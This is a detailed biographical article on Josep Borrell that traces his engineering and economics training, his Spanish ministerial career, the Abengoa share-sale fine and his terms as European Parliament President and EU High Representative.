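# Josep Borrell: engineer, Spanish minister and EU foreign policy chief

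## What did Borrell study, and what did he do in Spanish politics up to 1999?

Josep Borrell Fontelles is a Spanish engineer, economist and politician, born on 24 April 1947 in La Pobla de Segur, a Catalan village near the Pyrenees. He has belonged to the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE) since 1975. He was a senior finance official and then a minister under Felipe González, Spain's Socialist prime minister from 1982 to 1996. From December 2019 to November 2024 he was the European Union's High Representative, who conducts the EU's common foreign and security policy and is also a Vice-President of the European Commission. Kaja Kallas succeeded him.

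Most of the dates below come from Borrell's official CV, the European Commission's *Josep Borrell Fontelles*. The CV omits his years in industry, his local offices and his time as candidate for prime minister, so those details come from other biographies and press reports from the time.

| Years | Post | Different dates elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1982 | Mathematics teacher at university level, Madrid | 1982–2012 |
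| 1975–1982 | Engineer at the oil company Cepsa | |
| 1979–1983 | Member of Madrid's provincial council | |
| 1982–1984 | Secretary-General for Budget and Public Expenditure | |
| 1984–1991 | State Secretary for the Treasury | |
| 1986–2003 | Member of the Spanish parliament | 1986–2004; 1996–2004 |
| 1991–1996 | Minister of Public Works and Transport, later also of the Environment | |
| 1998–1999 | PSOE candidate for prime minister | |
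| 2004–2007 | President of the European Parliament | |
| 2007–2009 | Chair of the European Parliament's development committee | |
| 2010–2012 | President of the European University Institute, Florence | |
| 2013–2016 | Jean Monnet Chair, Complutense University of Madrid | 2013–2017 |
| 2018–2019 | Minister of Foreign Affairs | |
| 2019–2024 | High Representative and Vice-President of the European Commission | |

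*Short biography of Josep Borrell Fontelles* (2016), from CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, gives 1996–2004 for Borrell's time in parliament and 1982–2012 for his professorship. The 1996 start looks like a mistake, since he first won his Barcelona seat in the 1986 general election. *Borrell i Fontelles, Josep*, from the Historical Archives of the European Union, has him in parliament from 1986 to 2004. The later end date for the Jean Monnet Chair comes from the Spanish government's biography, *Minister for Foreign Affairs, the European Union and Cooperation* (La Moncloa).

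Biographers also disagree about his first office. CVCE's Spanish text, *Nota biográfica de Josep Borrell Fontelles* (2016), correctly places him on the *Diputación provincial*, the council that administered the province, because Madrid was not yet an autonomous region in 1979. CVCE's English text places him in Madrid's regional government, and the Historical Archives of the European Union in the "Madrid Parliament".

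### Engineering, mathematics and oil

Borrell began a degree in industrial engineering in Barcelona in 1964 but left after a year to study aeronautical engineering at the Technical University of Madrid, where he graduated in 1969. Scholarships, including a Fulbright, paid for much of his higher education. He earned a master's degree in applied mathematics at Stanford University, specialising in operations research, which uses mathematics to find the best way to run complicated systems such as refineries or transport networks. He also earned a master's degree in the economics and technology of the oil industry at the French Institute of Petroleum in Paris.

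He also studied economics at the Complutense University of Madrid, where he defended a doctoral thesis in May 1976. The university's record, *José Borrell Fontelles*, lists the thesis title as *Aplicaciones de la teoría del control óptimo a la planificación económica* ("Applications of optimal control theory to economic planning") and the supervisor as Manuel López Cachero.

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering something that changes over time. According to Rodríguez Uría, López Fernández and Pérez Gladish, in *Aplicaciones económicas del control óptimo*, its aim is to build abstract models of real dynamic systems that explain how a system behaves and make it possible to regulate it. The *state* describes the system at a given moment, for instance how many roads and factories a country has. The *control* is whatever the planner can choose, such as this year's investment. A rule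 of motion determines tomorrow's state from today's state and control. The *objective* is a single number that scores the whole path, and the task is to find the sequence of controls that gives the best score.

A small example, with illustrative numbers that do not come from Borrell's thesis, shows why this differs from making the best decision one year at a time. Suppose a country is short of 10 units of road and has two years to build. The state is the shortfall, and the control is the amount built each year. Building gets harder the more a country attempts at once, so a year's construction costs the square of the amount built. Congestion costs the square of the shortfall remaining at the end of each year. The objective is to minimize the total cost over both years.

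| Plan | Built in year 1 | Shortfall after year 1 | Built in year 2 | Shortfall after year 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything at once | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Build half each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| Minimise each year's cost separately | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 62.5 |
| Minimise the cost of both years together | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 60 |

The planner can solve the problem by working backwards. If a shortfall of *s* remains when year 2 begins, it is cheapest to build half of it, at a total cost of *s*²/2, split equally between construction and congestion. A shortfall left over from year 1 therefore costs *s*² in that year and another *s*²/2 in the next. The planner should choose the first year's building, *u*, to minimise *u*² + 1.5(10 − *u*)², which gives *u* = 6. At that point, building slightly more would raise this year's construction cost by 12 per unit and reduce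 congestion and later costs at the same rate, so the planner gains nothing by building more or less. Economists call this rate a shadow price. It is the value, over the whole plan, of a unit of road built now. A planner who looked only at the first year would set it too low and build 5.

Borrell taught mathematics at the aeronautical engineering school and the Complutense from 1972 to 1982. From 1975 to 1982 he also worked in the systems and information engineering department of Cepsa, a Spanish oil company. In 1982 he became associate professor of business mathematics at the University of Valladolid.

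### The budget and the tax administration

He entered politics through the Madrid branch of the PSOE during Spain's transition to democracy. In the 1979 municipal elections he was fifth on the party's list in Majadahonda, a town outside Madrid, and won a council seat. He also joined the provincial council, where he ran the finance department until he joined the national government.

The PSOE won an absolute majority in the general election of October 1982, and the new government made Borrell Secretary-General for Budget and Public Expenditure in the Ministry of Economy and Finance. He was 35, and his only experience with public money was in one province. Two years later he became State Secretary for the Treasury in the same ministry, in charge of the tax administration, and he held that post for seven years. Spain joined the European Economic Community (EEC) in 1986.

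Borrell became known to the public through a campaign against tax evasion that targeted famous people. His officials pursued the entertainers Marujita Díaz and Pedro Ruiz and, above all, Lola Flores, a singer and dancer whom almost every Spaniard knew. Vicente Clavero, a journalist who covered the economy and met Borrell at the time, later described the Flores case as a deliberate example. In his opinion column *El listón de Borrell*, Clavero argues that the case persuaded many Spaniards that the tax office was serious, and that it raised compliance more than any other measure before or since.

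The first half of that is easy to believe. A tax office can audit only a small share of returns, so compliance depends a good deal on how likely people think they are to be caught, and one front-page case can change that for millions at once. The claim that nothing else did as much is harder to accept. Clavero gives no figures for revenue or the number of returns, and without them there is no way to separate the effect of the celebrity cases from that of economic growth or ordinary administrative work in the same years.

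### Telephones before competition

González brought Borrell into the cabinet in March 1991 as Minister of Public Works and Transport, a post that also covered telecommunications. His ministry took on the environment as well after the 1993 election. Salvador Cot, a columnist for the Catalan weekly *El Temps*, recalled in his 1998 piece *"José Borrel" (sic)* that Borrell had applied European rules and removed roadside advertising hoardings, including those of the drinks company Osborne. Cot added that the Madrid newspaper *El Mundo* still held this against Borrell years later.

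Telephones were a larger problem. *La liberalización de las telecomunicaciones en España* (Calzada and Costas, 2016) reports that in 1990 only 32.4 per cent of Spain's population had access to a telephone, against an EEC average of 41.7 per cent. Many municipalities in Galicia, Asturias and Murcia had no coverage at all. Telefónica, the monopoly operator, had neither the money nor the organisation to meet the demand for new lines.

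Borrell launched the National Telecommunications Plan in 1991, and the cabinet approved it in February 1992. The plan separated the government's role more clearly from Telefónica's. The government was to make policy, much of which Telefónica had in practice made since the 1920s. The plan also scheduled investment to extend the network to the whole country. Between 1990 and 1994 the share of Spanish households with a telephone rose from 71 to 86 per cent.

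The new telephone lines needed funding. For years governments had held the monthly line rental and the price of local calls well below cost, and Telefónica had made up the difference with revenue from long-distance and international calls. In 1991 the ministry proposed to bring prices closer to costs. The overall increase was 5.8 per cent, but it fell on the calls that ordinary households made, and the public reacted so badly that the ministry did not change prices again until mid-1994. Borrell was not against competition as such, and he defended the change to the newspaper *ABC* as a necessary step in gradually removing the monopoly.

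In 1993 the European authorities proposed to open voice telephony fully to competition on 1 January 1998. Borrell threatened to block the whole liberalisation unless Spain got a delay of several years. Calzada and Costas explain that he wanted Spain to finish bringing the telephone to everyone first, to reduce inequalities between social groups and between regions. A regulated monopoly can charge some customers more than their service costs and spend the surplus on a line to a mountain village. When competitors take the profitable customers, the surplus disappears, and the state needs a more complicated and politically more difficult way to pay for that line.

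The threat led the European Commission to accept that member states should have universal coverage, prices in line with costs and an affordable basic service before they opened their markets. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland each received five extra years.

Calzada and Costas take seriously the suspicion that this was a favour to Telefónica, because the ministry and the company were very close, but they conclude that the main motive was to extend the network. The investment timetable of 1991 supports them, since it predates the dispute. It is less certain that Borrell chose the right means. Calzada and Costas cite the economist Scott Wallsten's work on 29 countries, in which governments that prolonged a monopoly to encourage investment ended up with fewer telephone lines than those that did not. But Spain's network grew quickly under the monopoly in the early 1990s, and nobody can know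 how it would have grown with competitors.

Spain hardly used the five-year delay that Borrell had won. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 required countries that wanted to join the single currency to reduce inflation, and the Economy Ministry, under Pedro Solbes from July 1993, came to see competition in telephony as a way to cut prices. Borrell's ministry wanted to go slowly. The dispute came to a head in August 1994, when a new adjustment of Telefónica's prices raised inflation more than expected. González told his ministers to settle on one policy, and in October 1994 the cabinet agreed to give up the delay and open the market on 1 January 1998. It kept Borrell's aim of national coverage, with a deadline of 1996, but provided no new price changes to pay for it. The PSOE had already lost its absolute majority and could not complete many of the reforms before it lost the 1996 election. José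 María Aznar's conservative government opened the market in November 1998.

### The primary of 1998 and the resignation of 1999

Borrell returned to the opposition benches as a member for Barcelona. In 1997 González gave up the party leadership, and a congress replaced him with Joaquín Almunia, another former minister and González's preferred successor. Almunia then agreed to let the members choose the candidate for prime minister, expecting the vote to strengthen his authority. Borrell stood against him. The Independent's *Gonzalez casts long shadow on Spain's left* called the contest the first of its kind in the party's 120 years. Others call it the first national primary since the Second Republic of the 1930s.

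Almost the whole party leadership backed Almunia. Casado (1998), in the weekly *Tiempo*, listed González, the NATO secretary-general Javier Solana and the presidents of Andalusia and Castilla-La Mancha among Almunia's supporters, and described the split as one between the settled and the discontented. Borrell's best-known allies were the president of Extremadura and a number of former ministers and mayors. Ordinary members had once seen Borrell as a technocrat, an ambitious young man in the Economy Ministry. According to Casado, that changed after 1991, when he began to visit local branches and attack the idea that markets would create jobs by themselves. Casado also credited his strong performance in television debates during the 1993 campaign. During the primary, Borrell softened his criticism of the party's past and offered renewal without a purge.

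On 24 April 1998 Borrell won 114,254 votes, or 55 per cent, to Almunia's 92,860. Almunia carried only Andalusia, Castilla-La Mancha and the Basque Country. *De Borrell a Sánchez* (Luena López and López Vega, 2023) treats the vote as the start of two decades of reform in how the PSOE governs itself.

The members had chosen a candidate, however, without removing Almunia as party leader. El Temps' *Sense temps per a celebracions* (1998) reported that Almunia wanted to resign. He stayed because a new leadership contest threatened to split the party just as the primary had revived it. Almunia continued to run the party organisation, while Borrell led the parliamentary group and became leader of the opposition. Spaniards called this arrangement the *bicefalia*, or two-headed leadership. The two men did not always agree on policy, and Borrell had no control over the regional party chiefs, most of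 whom had voted against him.

His first big test came within three weeks, in the annual State of the Nation debate of May 1998, and he did badly. Pujante and Morales López (2003), in *Intervención del líder de la oposición Josep Borrell en el debate*, analysed his speech using classical rhetoric and were surprised to find it well constructed. They blamed his failure on the delivery and the setting. Borrell did not adapt his prepared speech to the mood of the chamber, and he interrupted it to disparage it and to gesture at part of his audience. In their view, the debate began the decline that ended his leadership.

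That probably puts too much weight on one speech. Nash (1999), in *Spanish Socialists enter election campaign leaderless*, also mentions the poor showing against Aznar, but she mainly blames Borrell's failure to build the alliances he needed in a party of regional fiefdoms, and a hostile party executive that undermined him throughout. González openly disliked him. Without a loyal party machine, Borrell was less able to survive a bad speech.

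Borrell's resignation stemmed from his years at the Treasury. In the spring of 1999 investigators were looking into two former senior tax officials, José María Huguet and Ernesto de Aguiar, who had worked under him in Catalonia when he was State Secretary. The two men admitted to evading more than £2 million in tax by moving money to Swiss accounts, according to The Irish Times' *Spanish Socialist Party in disarray*. Borrell was not under investigation, but he disclosed in his resignation statement that in 1986 he and his then wife had put one million pesetas, about £5,000, into a stock market scheme that the two officials ran, and had received 1,120,000 pesetas back a little over a year later. The gain was 12 per cent, at a time when official interest rates were above 16 per cent.

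He resigned as candidate on Friday 14 May 1999. He said he had committed no crime but that keeping within the law was not enough to settle doubts about his ethics. *Spanish socialist quits race* in The Irish Times reported him as saying he also wanted to spare the party any harm. Local, regional and European elections were a month away, and the PSOE was almost six points behind Aznar's party in the polls. Clavero holds that Borrell had nothing to do with the fraud and that his enemies inside the PSOE used it to get rid of him. The small sums support the first claim. The hostility within the party is well documented, but Borrell made the decision to resign himself, and it surprised the party. The executive postponed choosing a new candidate until after the June elections, and Borrell kept his seat in parliament.

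## How did he come to lead the European Parliament, and how did he return to government?

Borrell chaired the Spanish parliament's joint committee on European Union affairs from October 1999, five months after he resigned as candidate, until 2004. The committee had little influence. Borrell explained in CVCE's *Transcription of the interview with Josep Borrell Fontelles* (2014) that Danish ministers had to set out their position to parliament before negotiating in Brussels, and sometimes left with binding instructions. Spain's parliament was so instinctively pro-European that it hardly looked at European business. That changed in 2002, when the EU began to discuss a constitution and Borrell represented the Spanish parliament in the talks.

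### The Convention on the Future of Europe

National governments normally negotiate EU treaties among themselves, but for this treaty they first called a Convention of delegates from governments, national parliaments, the European Parliament and the Commission. It met from February 2002 to July 2003 under the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. The delegates' official task was to simplify the existing treaties, but they went further and drafted a constitution. Borrell joined the working groups on external action and economic governance, according to Foro de Foros' *Borrell Fontelles, Josep*.

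He wanted the constitution to refer to a federal model. An early draft of the first article contained the word "federal", but the final version left it out after the British government objected. He also wanted an explicit mention of equality between women and men, which the constitution lists among the Union's objectives. As a secularist, he opposed any reference to Europe's Christian heritage, although Aznar's government in Madrid favoured one. The preamble refers to Europe's "cultural, religious and humanist inheritance" without naming a religion. Many other delegates shared his views on equality and religion, so he can't take much personal credit for those outcomes.

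Borrell later thought the Convention had failed on economic policy. The argument was that countries sharing a currency also needed to coordinate their budgets and taxes, or the euro would be in trouble in a serious crisis. He recalled that the matter came up but that there was no will to act on it. He said this with hindsight, in July 2011, during such a crisis. He was harder on himself about the constitution's name. He and the other Spaniards had expected the word "constitution" to excite the public, but it made people afraid of a European superstate.

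### The vote of July 2004

The PSOE returned to power in March 2004 under José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, who chose Borrell to head the party's list for the European elections in June. The list won 25 of Spain's 54 seats. On 20 July, at its first sitting, the new European Parliament elected Borrell as its President. He was the first new member to win the post since the first direct elections in 1979.

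Borrell owed the presidency to an agreement between the two largest groups, the centre-right European People's Party–European Democrats and the Socialists, which had a majority only together. Their German leaders, Hans-Gert Pöttering and Martin Schulz, agreed that a Socialist would preside for the first half of the five-year term and a conservative, most likely Pöttering, for the second. Borrell served two and a half years, not the two given in DW's *Spanish Socialist Elected Head of EU Parliament* (2004), and Pöttering succeeded him in January 2007.

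| Candidate | Background | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Josep Borrell | Spanish Socialist | 388 |
| Bronisław Geremek | Polish Liberal and former dissident | 208 |
| Francis Wurtz | French communist | 51 |

Borrell won on the first ballot, with 60 per cent of the votes cast for the three candidates. Geremek, one of his opponents, had symbolic appeal because Poland and nine other countries had joined the EU less than three months earlier.

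The smaller groups were angry. European Sources Online's *Borrell confirmed in top job* (2004) records that Monica Frassoni, joint leader of the Greens, asked what signal it sent to the public when two groups settled the result before anyone voted. Graham Watson, the Liberal leader, called the alliance "unnatural" and said that citizens were tired of the opaque way the EU took decisions. Poul Nyrup Rasmussen, president of the Party of European Socialists, replied that the agreement was purely technical. Pöttering defended it as a matter of taking turns. He told DW that the Socialists had not held the presidency for seven and a half years and would have had to wait twelve and a half if the others had shut them out again.

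Pöttering had a reasonable case that the deal was fair to both groups. Watson was also in a weak position to complain, since the previous President, Pat Cox, was a Liberal who had shared the last term with a French conservative under a similar arrangement. But taking turns doesn't address the complaint that the deal was opaque. People who voted in June had no way of knowing that a vote for the centre-right would help to install a Spanish Socialist in July. The deal's defenders also didn't explain why the Socialists' turn should go to a man with no experience of the Parliament.

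### What the President could do

The President of the European Parliament chairs its full sittings, signs the annual budget, co-signs EU laws and speaks for the Parliament at meetings of national leaders. The role is prominent but carries few decision-making powers. The Parliament as a whole had more power. In 2004 it shared power over rules on business, transport, labour and the environment, could dismiss the Commission, and had a say in an annual budget of about $124 billion, according to The Washington Times (2004).

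Borrell promised to bring the Parliament closer to the public, starting with its language. He said nobody could connect with citizens by using phrases like "Lisbon strategy" and "financial perspectives". A dispute over the new European Commission did get the public's attention. In October 2004 José Manuel Barroso, the incoming Commission president, presented his team for approval. It included Rocco Buttiglione, an Italian conservative who had told a parliamentary committee that he considered homosexuality a sin. The Parliament could accept or reject the Commission only as a whole. Barroso withdrew the team before the vote when it became clear that he might lose, and Italy replaced Buttiglione. Borrell later said the Parliament had "rejected" this Commission, which is true in effect, though no such vote took place. The pressure on Barroso came from the committees and the political groups,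 while Borrell's role was to preside over the Parliament.

He had a more direct role in the EU's long-term budget, because while President he chaired a temporary committee that prepared the Parliament's position on spending for 2007–2013. This was the first such budget for a Union of 25 members. In December 2005 the governments agreed on a total of about €862 billion. The Parliament refused to accept it as it stood, and the two sides settled the following May on about €864 billion. The increase was small, but the refusal did force the governments to negotiate.

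The constitution was Borrell's "immediate priority" when he took office, and it failed during his term. Spaniards approved it by a large majority in February 2005, but French voters rejected it in May and Dutch voters in June. The President of the Parliament had no power over national referendums. Borrell concluded that people had voted less against the text than against globalisation, competition from abroad and the loss of national identity. He also saw confusion over social policy while presiding over the chamber, where the right applauded Tony Blair, the British Labour prime minister, more than the left did, and the left applauded Jean-Claude Juncker, Luxembourg's conservative prime minister, more than the right did. Governments signed the replacement, the Treaty of Lisbon, in December 2007, after Borrell's term had ended.

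He also used the presidency to speak to foreign leaders. At a summit in Lahti, Finland, in 2006, he told Vladimir Putin that he was a human rights offender, according to Berlin Policy Journal's admiring profile, *Close-Up*. In his last weeks in office he welcomed members from Romania and Bulgaria, and he thought the Parliament had coped well with its extra members and languages. He was less satisfied with his progress on his original promise, and admitted in 2011 that he still did not know how to interest citizens in European politics. He said the Parliament gets little news coverage because it works by agreement.

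From 2007 to 2009 he chaired the Parliament's development committee, which oversees EU aid to poorer countries, and sat in the joint assembly of European, African, Caribbean and Pacific parliamentarians. He left the Parliament in 2009.

### Florence and Abengoa

In 2009 Borrell joined the board of Abengoa, an engineering and renewable energy company based in Seville. He also chaired its international advisory committee. In the same Público column that praised Borrell's tax campaign, Clavero puts his pay at €300,000 a year between 2010 and 2016. Around the time he joined Abengoa, Borrell also became president of the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate research institute outside Florence that European governments fund. EUI's *A Warm Welcome to Josep Borrell* (2009) dates the handover ceremony to 16 December 2009, and he started in January 2010.

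He thought the institute had drifted from its purpose, telling CVCE that it trained good university lecturers but did not contribute enough to the debate on European integration. He told the professors to do research that policymakers could use. Berlin Policy Journal credits this push with an annual "State of the Union" conference, a centre on migration policy, a programme on global governance, and chairs on the governance of the monetary union and on energy and climate change.

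The last of those subjects was also Abengoa's business. In May 2011 Borrell, as president of the institute, opened a summer school on energy and climate change in Seville that Abengoa's foundation had helped organise. Construible's *La Fundación Focus-Abengoa y la Universidad Menéndez* (2011) reported that two other Abengoa directors took part in the opening. The event was no secret, but it shows how closely his two jobs overlapped, since a company that sells solar plants benefits from its association with the head of a public research institute.

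In April 2012 he stepped down from the EUI amid allegations of a conflict of interest for failing to disclose his financial relationship with Abengoa. He stayed on the company's board. Research Professional News' *Law professor leads European University Institute* (2012) reported that Marise Cremona, a professor of European law, took over temporarily on 9 June. The EUI's 2012 annual report mentions his departure among the year's "comings and goings" but gives no reason for it.

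By November 2015 Abengoa was close to collapse, with net debt of €6.3 billion. On 24 November Borrell ordered the sale of 10,000 Abengoa shares for €9,030. The next day the company took a first step towards insolvency proceedings and its share price crashed. The official notice, BOE's *Resolución de 15 de noviembre de 2018* (2018), says he made the sale on behalf of a third party, and Berlin Policy Journal says the shares belonged to his wife.

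Spain's stock market regulator, the CNMV, opened a case on 13 July 2017. According to Devereux (2018), in *Spanish Foreign Minister Sanctioned for Sale of Abengoa Stock*, the regulator believed that Borrell, as a director, knew price-sensitive information that the company had not yet published. On 27 September 2018, by which time Borrell was foreign minister, the regulator's council found him responsible for a "very serious" infringement of the securities law and fined him €30,000, more than three times what the sale had raised. The case became public in October, and the fine appeared in Spain's official gazette on 27 November.

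Borrell admitted that the sale "was not appropriate" at that moment and could look irregular, but he denied using inside information. He argued in El Nacional that someone who had such information and wanted to save the family's money would not have sold only 8 per cent of the portfolio. By his figures, the remaining 92 per cent was worth about €104,000 at that day's price.

This is a fair argument about his motives, but it does not answer the charge. The law forbids anyone with inside information to trade on it, for himself or for anyone else, whatever the size of the sale. It is also hard to see how a director could have known nothing of the company's condition the day before it took such a step. Borrell at first said he was discussing an appeal with his lawyers, then decided against one. He said that a minister fighting the regulator would create a conflict of interest with the economy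 ministry, though VilaWeb (2018) reported that he still disagreed completely with the decision. As a result, no court tested the regulator's evidence or his defence.

The conservative People's Party (PP) and the left-wing Podemos both demanded that he leave the government. Pablo Casado, the PP's leader, called the sale extremely serious, according to The Diplomat in Spain (2018). Borrell refused to resign. "For God's sake, we're talking about 9,000 euros," he told reporters, in El Nacional's translation. In 1999 he had given up his candidacy over an investigation into two of his former officials, although he was not under investigation himself. He said then that keeping within the law was not enough, but in 2018 a regulator had found that he broke it. Berlin Policy Journal says he never used power to get rich and cites his austere lifestyle as proof. That evidence is weak because he had a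 €300,000 directorship, although he held it while out of government and the share sale brought in very little.

The affair came up again in 2019, when Euro Weekly News' *Not necessarily fair shares* (2019) reported that members of the European Parliament from Podemos, the far-right Vox and the Catalan independence parties would raise it at his hearing for High Representative. It also led to a court case, after a member of the public asked for details of the file and the CNMV argued that everything in it was confidential. Spain's transparency council, two lower courts and, in March 2022, the Supreme Court all disagreed. Infobae's *The Supreme Court rejects that the CNMV file on Borrell is confidential* (2022) explains that the regulator may still withhold particular items, for instance where disclosure would harm someone or interfere with market supervision. The judges did not reconsider the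 fine.

### The case against Catalan independence

Borrell returned to Spanish politics through the debate over Catalan independence. In 2015 the Catalan government was campaigning to leave Spain, partly by arguing that Spain took far more from Catalonia in tax than it gave back. The gap was usually put at €16 billion a year. Borrell co-wrote a short book against this argument, *Las cuentas y los cuentos de la independencia* ("The sums and the stories of independence").

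The size of the gap depends on how one counts. One method compares the taxes Catalans pay with the money the Spanish state spends inside Catalonia, which produces large figures such as the €16 billion. It counts spending on a Spanish embassy in Tokyo or a naval base in Cádiz as money lost to Catalonia. A second method gives Catalans a share of such spending, because they benefit from it too, and the gap shrinks. The second method is the better guide to what independence would bring, since a new state would have to pay for its own embassies and armed forces. Because Catalonia is richer than the Spanish average, it would pay in more than it received under almost any system that taxes by income. Borrell could therefore dispute the €16 billion figure without denying that there was a gap. Many people also supported independence for other reasons, such as language and self-government, which no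 calculation could settle.

On 1 October 2017 the Catalan government held an independence referendum that Spain had declared illegal. A week later Borrell spoke at a rally for Spanish unity in Barcelona. The organisers claimed that more than 900,000 people attended, while the city police estimated 350,000. He asked the crowd not to put up more borders and held up the flag of the European Union, which he called "our *estelada*", after the starred flag of the independence movement. He took part in a second rally on 29 October, two days after the Catalan parliament had declared independence. According to Berlin Policy Journal, his own career also supported the case for unity, because the success of a Catalan in Madrid made it harder to claim that Spain oppressed Catalans.

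Borrell had also stood by Pedro Sánchez when much of the PSOE's leadership wanted to remove him, and he helped write the manifesto for Sánchez's successful campaign for the party leadership in May 2017. On 1 June 2018 Sánchez brought down the conservative government with a vote of no confidence. He made Borrell foreign minister, and on 7 June Borrell returned to the cabinet after 22 years away.

### Foreign minister, June 2018 to November 2019

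Sánchez's party held about a quarter of the seats in parliament, which made ambitious legislation hard to pass, but a foreign minister relies less on new laws than most other ministers do.

Britain's departure from the EU gave Spain unusual leverage to press its claim to Gibraltar, the British territory on its southern coast, although Britain had shown no sign of giving way on sovereignty. Borrell chose not to raise the claim in the exit talks. He kept his conservative predecessor's negotiating team and approach, and concentrated on the Campo de Gibraltar, the poor Spanish district next door. He said it was unacceptable that one of the richest territories in the world per head should have "a flatland of underdevelopment" around it. In November 2018 he signed four memoranda with Britain, on citizens' rights, tobacco, the environment, and police and customs cooperation. They dealt with everyday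 problems such as cigarette smuggling and the position of cross-border workers.

Spain recognised the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in February 2019. When an uprising against Nicolás Maduro's government failed that spring, Leopoldo López, another opposition leader, took refuge with the Spanish embassy in Caracas. Borrell let him stay but said he would not allow the embassy to become a centre of political activism. This protected López and kept Spain's channel to Maduro's government open. In December 2018, Borrell had also pressed the EU to get involved in Nicaragua's political crisis.

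He reorganised the office that looked after Spain's reputation abroad. Since 2012 a high commissioner for the "Spain Brand" had done this largely alone, answering to the prime minister's office. Borrell replaced the post with a Secretary of State for Global Spain, a senior position inside his own ministry, held by Irene Lozano.

In these years Borrell accused Europe of "ostrich politics" on migration and called the council of EU foreign ministers "more a valley of tears than a centre of decision-making", according to The Guardian. In his account, ministers heard about one tragedy, expressed their concern and moved on to the next.

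In May 2019 he headed the PSOE's list for the European Parliament again and won a seat. He was due to leave the ministry on 28 June but changed his mind just before then and went to Panama with King Felipe VI for the new president's inauguration, as The Diplomat in Spain's *Borrell se reengancha a la visita del Rey a Panamá* (2019) reported. He gave up the seat before the Parliament first sat. Sánchez was only acting prime minister and could not be sure of winning a new term, and the two had agreed not to leave the foreign ministry empty indefinitely. Within days EU leaders nominated Borrell as High Representative. He left the ministry at the end of November, before Spain had a new government, and the defence minister, Margarita Robles, ran it alongside her own.

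## What could he do as EU foreign policy chief, and what did he do?

On 1 December 2019 Borrell became the EU's High Representative, a post with many responsibilities but little power to make decisions. National leaders, meeting as the European Council, choose the High Representative by qualified majority with the Commission president's agreement, and can dismiss him in the same way. Under Article 18 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), he proposes foreign and defence policy and carries it out "as mandated by the Council", the body in which national ministers meet.

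The High Representative works in two EU institutions. In the Council, he chairs meetings of foreign, defence and development ministers. In the Commission, he coordinates policies that have effects abroad, such as trade, aid and migration. He also directs the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, which is separate from both institutions and runs 144 delegations. As head of the European Defence Agency, he encourages national armed forces to develop and buy equipment together.

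The double role was meant to combine the EU's economic weight with its diplomacy, but it only partly did so. In his end-of-term essay *The difficult process of learning to "speak the language of power"* (2024), Borrell explained that the High Representative was also supposed to chair the meetings of trade ministers but had not done so for several years. In his speech *Defense* (2024), he complained that governments had created the Defence Agency without funding it, while the Commission had money for defence but no mandate.

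Under Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), most foreign policy decisions require unanimity, so one government can stop a proposal by voting against it. A government can instead abstain and make a formal declaration. It then doesn't have to apply the decision, but accepts that the decision commits the EU. These abstentions block a proposal only if the governments making them represent at least a third of the member states and a third of the population.

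In a few cases ministers can decide by qualified majority, which normally means 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. For example, they can do so when they implement an earlier decision or when national leaders have asked the High Representative for the proposal. Even then, a government can prevent the vote by citing vital national interests. These exceptions never apply to military matters.

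Borrell had some powers of his own. He could put proposals to ministers, summon them within 48 hours in an emergency, and conduct talks with foreign governments on the EU's behalf. He could also delay action, as in March 2024, when he stalled an attempt by nine foreign ministers to sanction Iran over its missiles and drones because he thought it might damage nuclear diplomacy.

### A veto over Belarus

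In August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko, who had ruled Belarus since 1994, claimed a landslide in a fraudulent election, and his police beat and jailed protesters. Borrell held a video meeting of foreign ministers on 14 August, five days after the vote. They agreed in principle to sanction those responsible, and officials began drawing up a list of people who would face travel bans and asset freezes.

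No government objected to punishing the Belarusians, but on 21 September Cyprus refused to approve the list unless the EU also sanctioned Turkey, which was exploring for gas in waters that Cyprus claims. Borrell could put the list on the agenda and argue for it, but he could not override a single government's veto.

The dispute went to the national leaders, who met on 1 October and agreed on a strongly worded warning to Turkey instead of the sanctions Cyprus wanted. Cyprus then dropped its veto, and on 2 October the Council sanctioned 40 people. This was seven weeks after the ministers' first agreement, and Britain and Canada had already imposed their own sanctions. The EU did not add Lukashenko himself to its list until November.

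Sometimes EU member states did not agree at all. Borrell called Ethiopia one of his biggest frustrations of 2021 because they would not impose sanctions over mass rape and killings in the Tigray war.

### "The language of power"

The European Council (2019) named Borrell as its candidate for foreign policy chief on 2 July 2019, together with Ursula von der Leyen for Commission president and Christine Lagarde for president of the European Central Bank. It elected Charles Michel as its president at the same meeting. Borrell was the only Socialist of the four. Von der Leyen agreed to his appointment by letter on 26 July. The European Council's formal decision (2019) set his term to end on 31 October 2024, but he stayed a month longer because the next Commission started late.

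He still had to face the European Parliament, which questions each candidate before it votes on a new Commission. Agence Europe's *Josep Borrell wishes to achieve unity of purpose between Member States* reported that he promised in written answers to go beyond the "minimum common denominator" when governments disagreed. At his hearing on 7 October, members asked how he would get governments to agree on Russia or defence. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Hearing with High Representative/Vice President-designate Josep Borrell*, he replied that governments needed a "shared strategic culture" and empathy for one another's views. He also promised that his first visit would be to Pristina, the capital of Kosovo, which Spain does not recognise as a state.

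The hearing is best known for Borrell's statement that the EU had to learn "the language of power". He meant that the EU already had the means to influence other countries, above all its trade policy, but did not use them strategically. Agence Europe's *Josep Borrell's candidacy for the post of High Representative the Union* (2019) reported that every political group except the far-right Identity and Democracy backed him the next day.

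### The Strategic Compass and arms for Ukraine

Borrell's main attempt to supply the missing strategy was the Strategic Compass, the EU's security and defence plan. Work on it began early in his term, starting with a shared analysis of the threats governments faced. The EEAS drafted the text and governments negotiated it. Borrell presented a draft in November 2021, warning that "Europe is in danger". He later recalled that people had smiled and thought he was trying to sell his product. Ministers adopted the final version on 21 March 2022, less than a month after Russia invaded Ukraine.

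The Strategic Compass's most concrete promise was a force of up to 5,000 soldiers by 2025, for tasks such as evacuating Europeans from a collapsing country. The EU held its first live military exercise in 2023, at Cádiz in Spain. The Compass did not create a European army, and governments kept control of their troops and defence budgets. Those budgets rose sharply after 2022, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more likely cause than the Compass.

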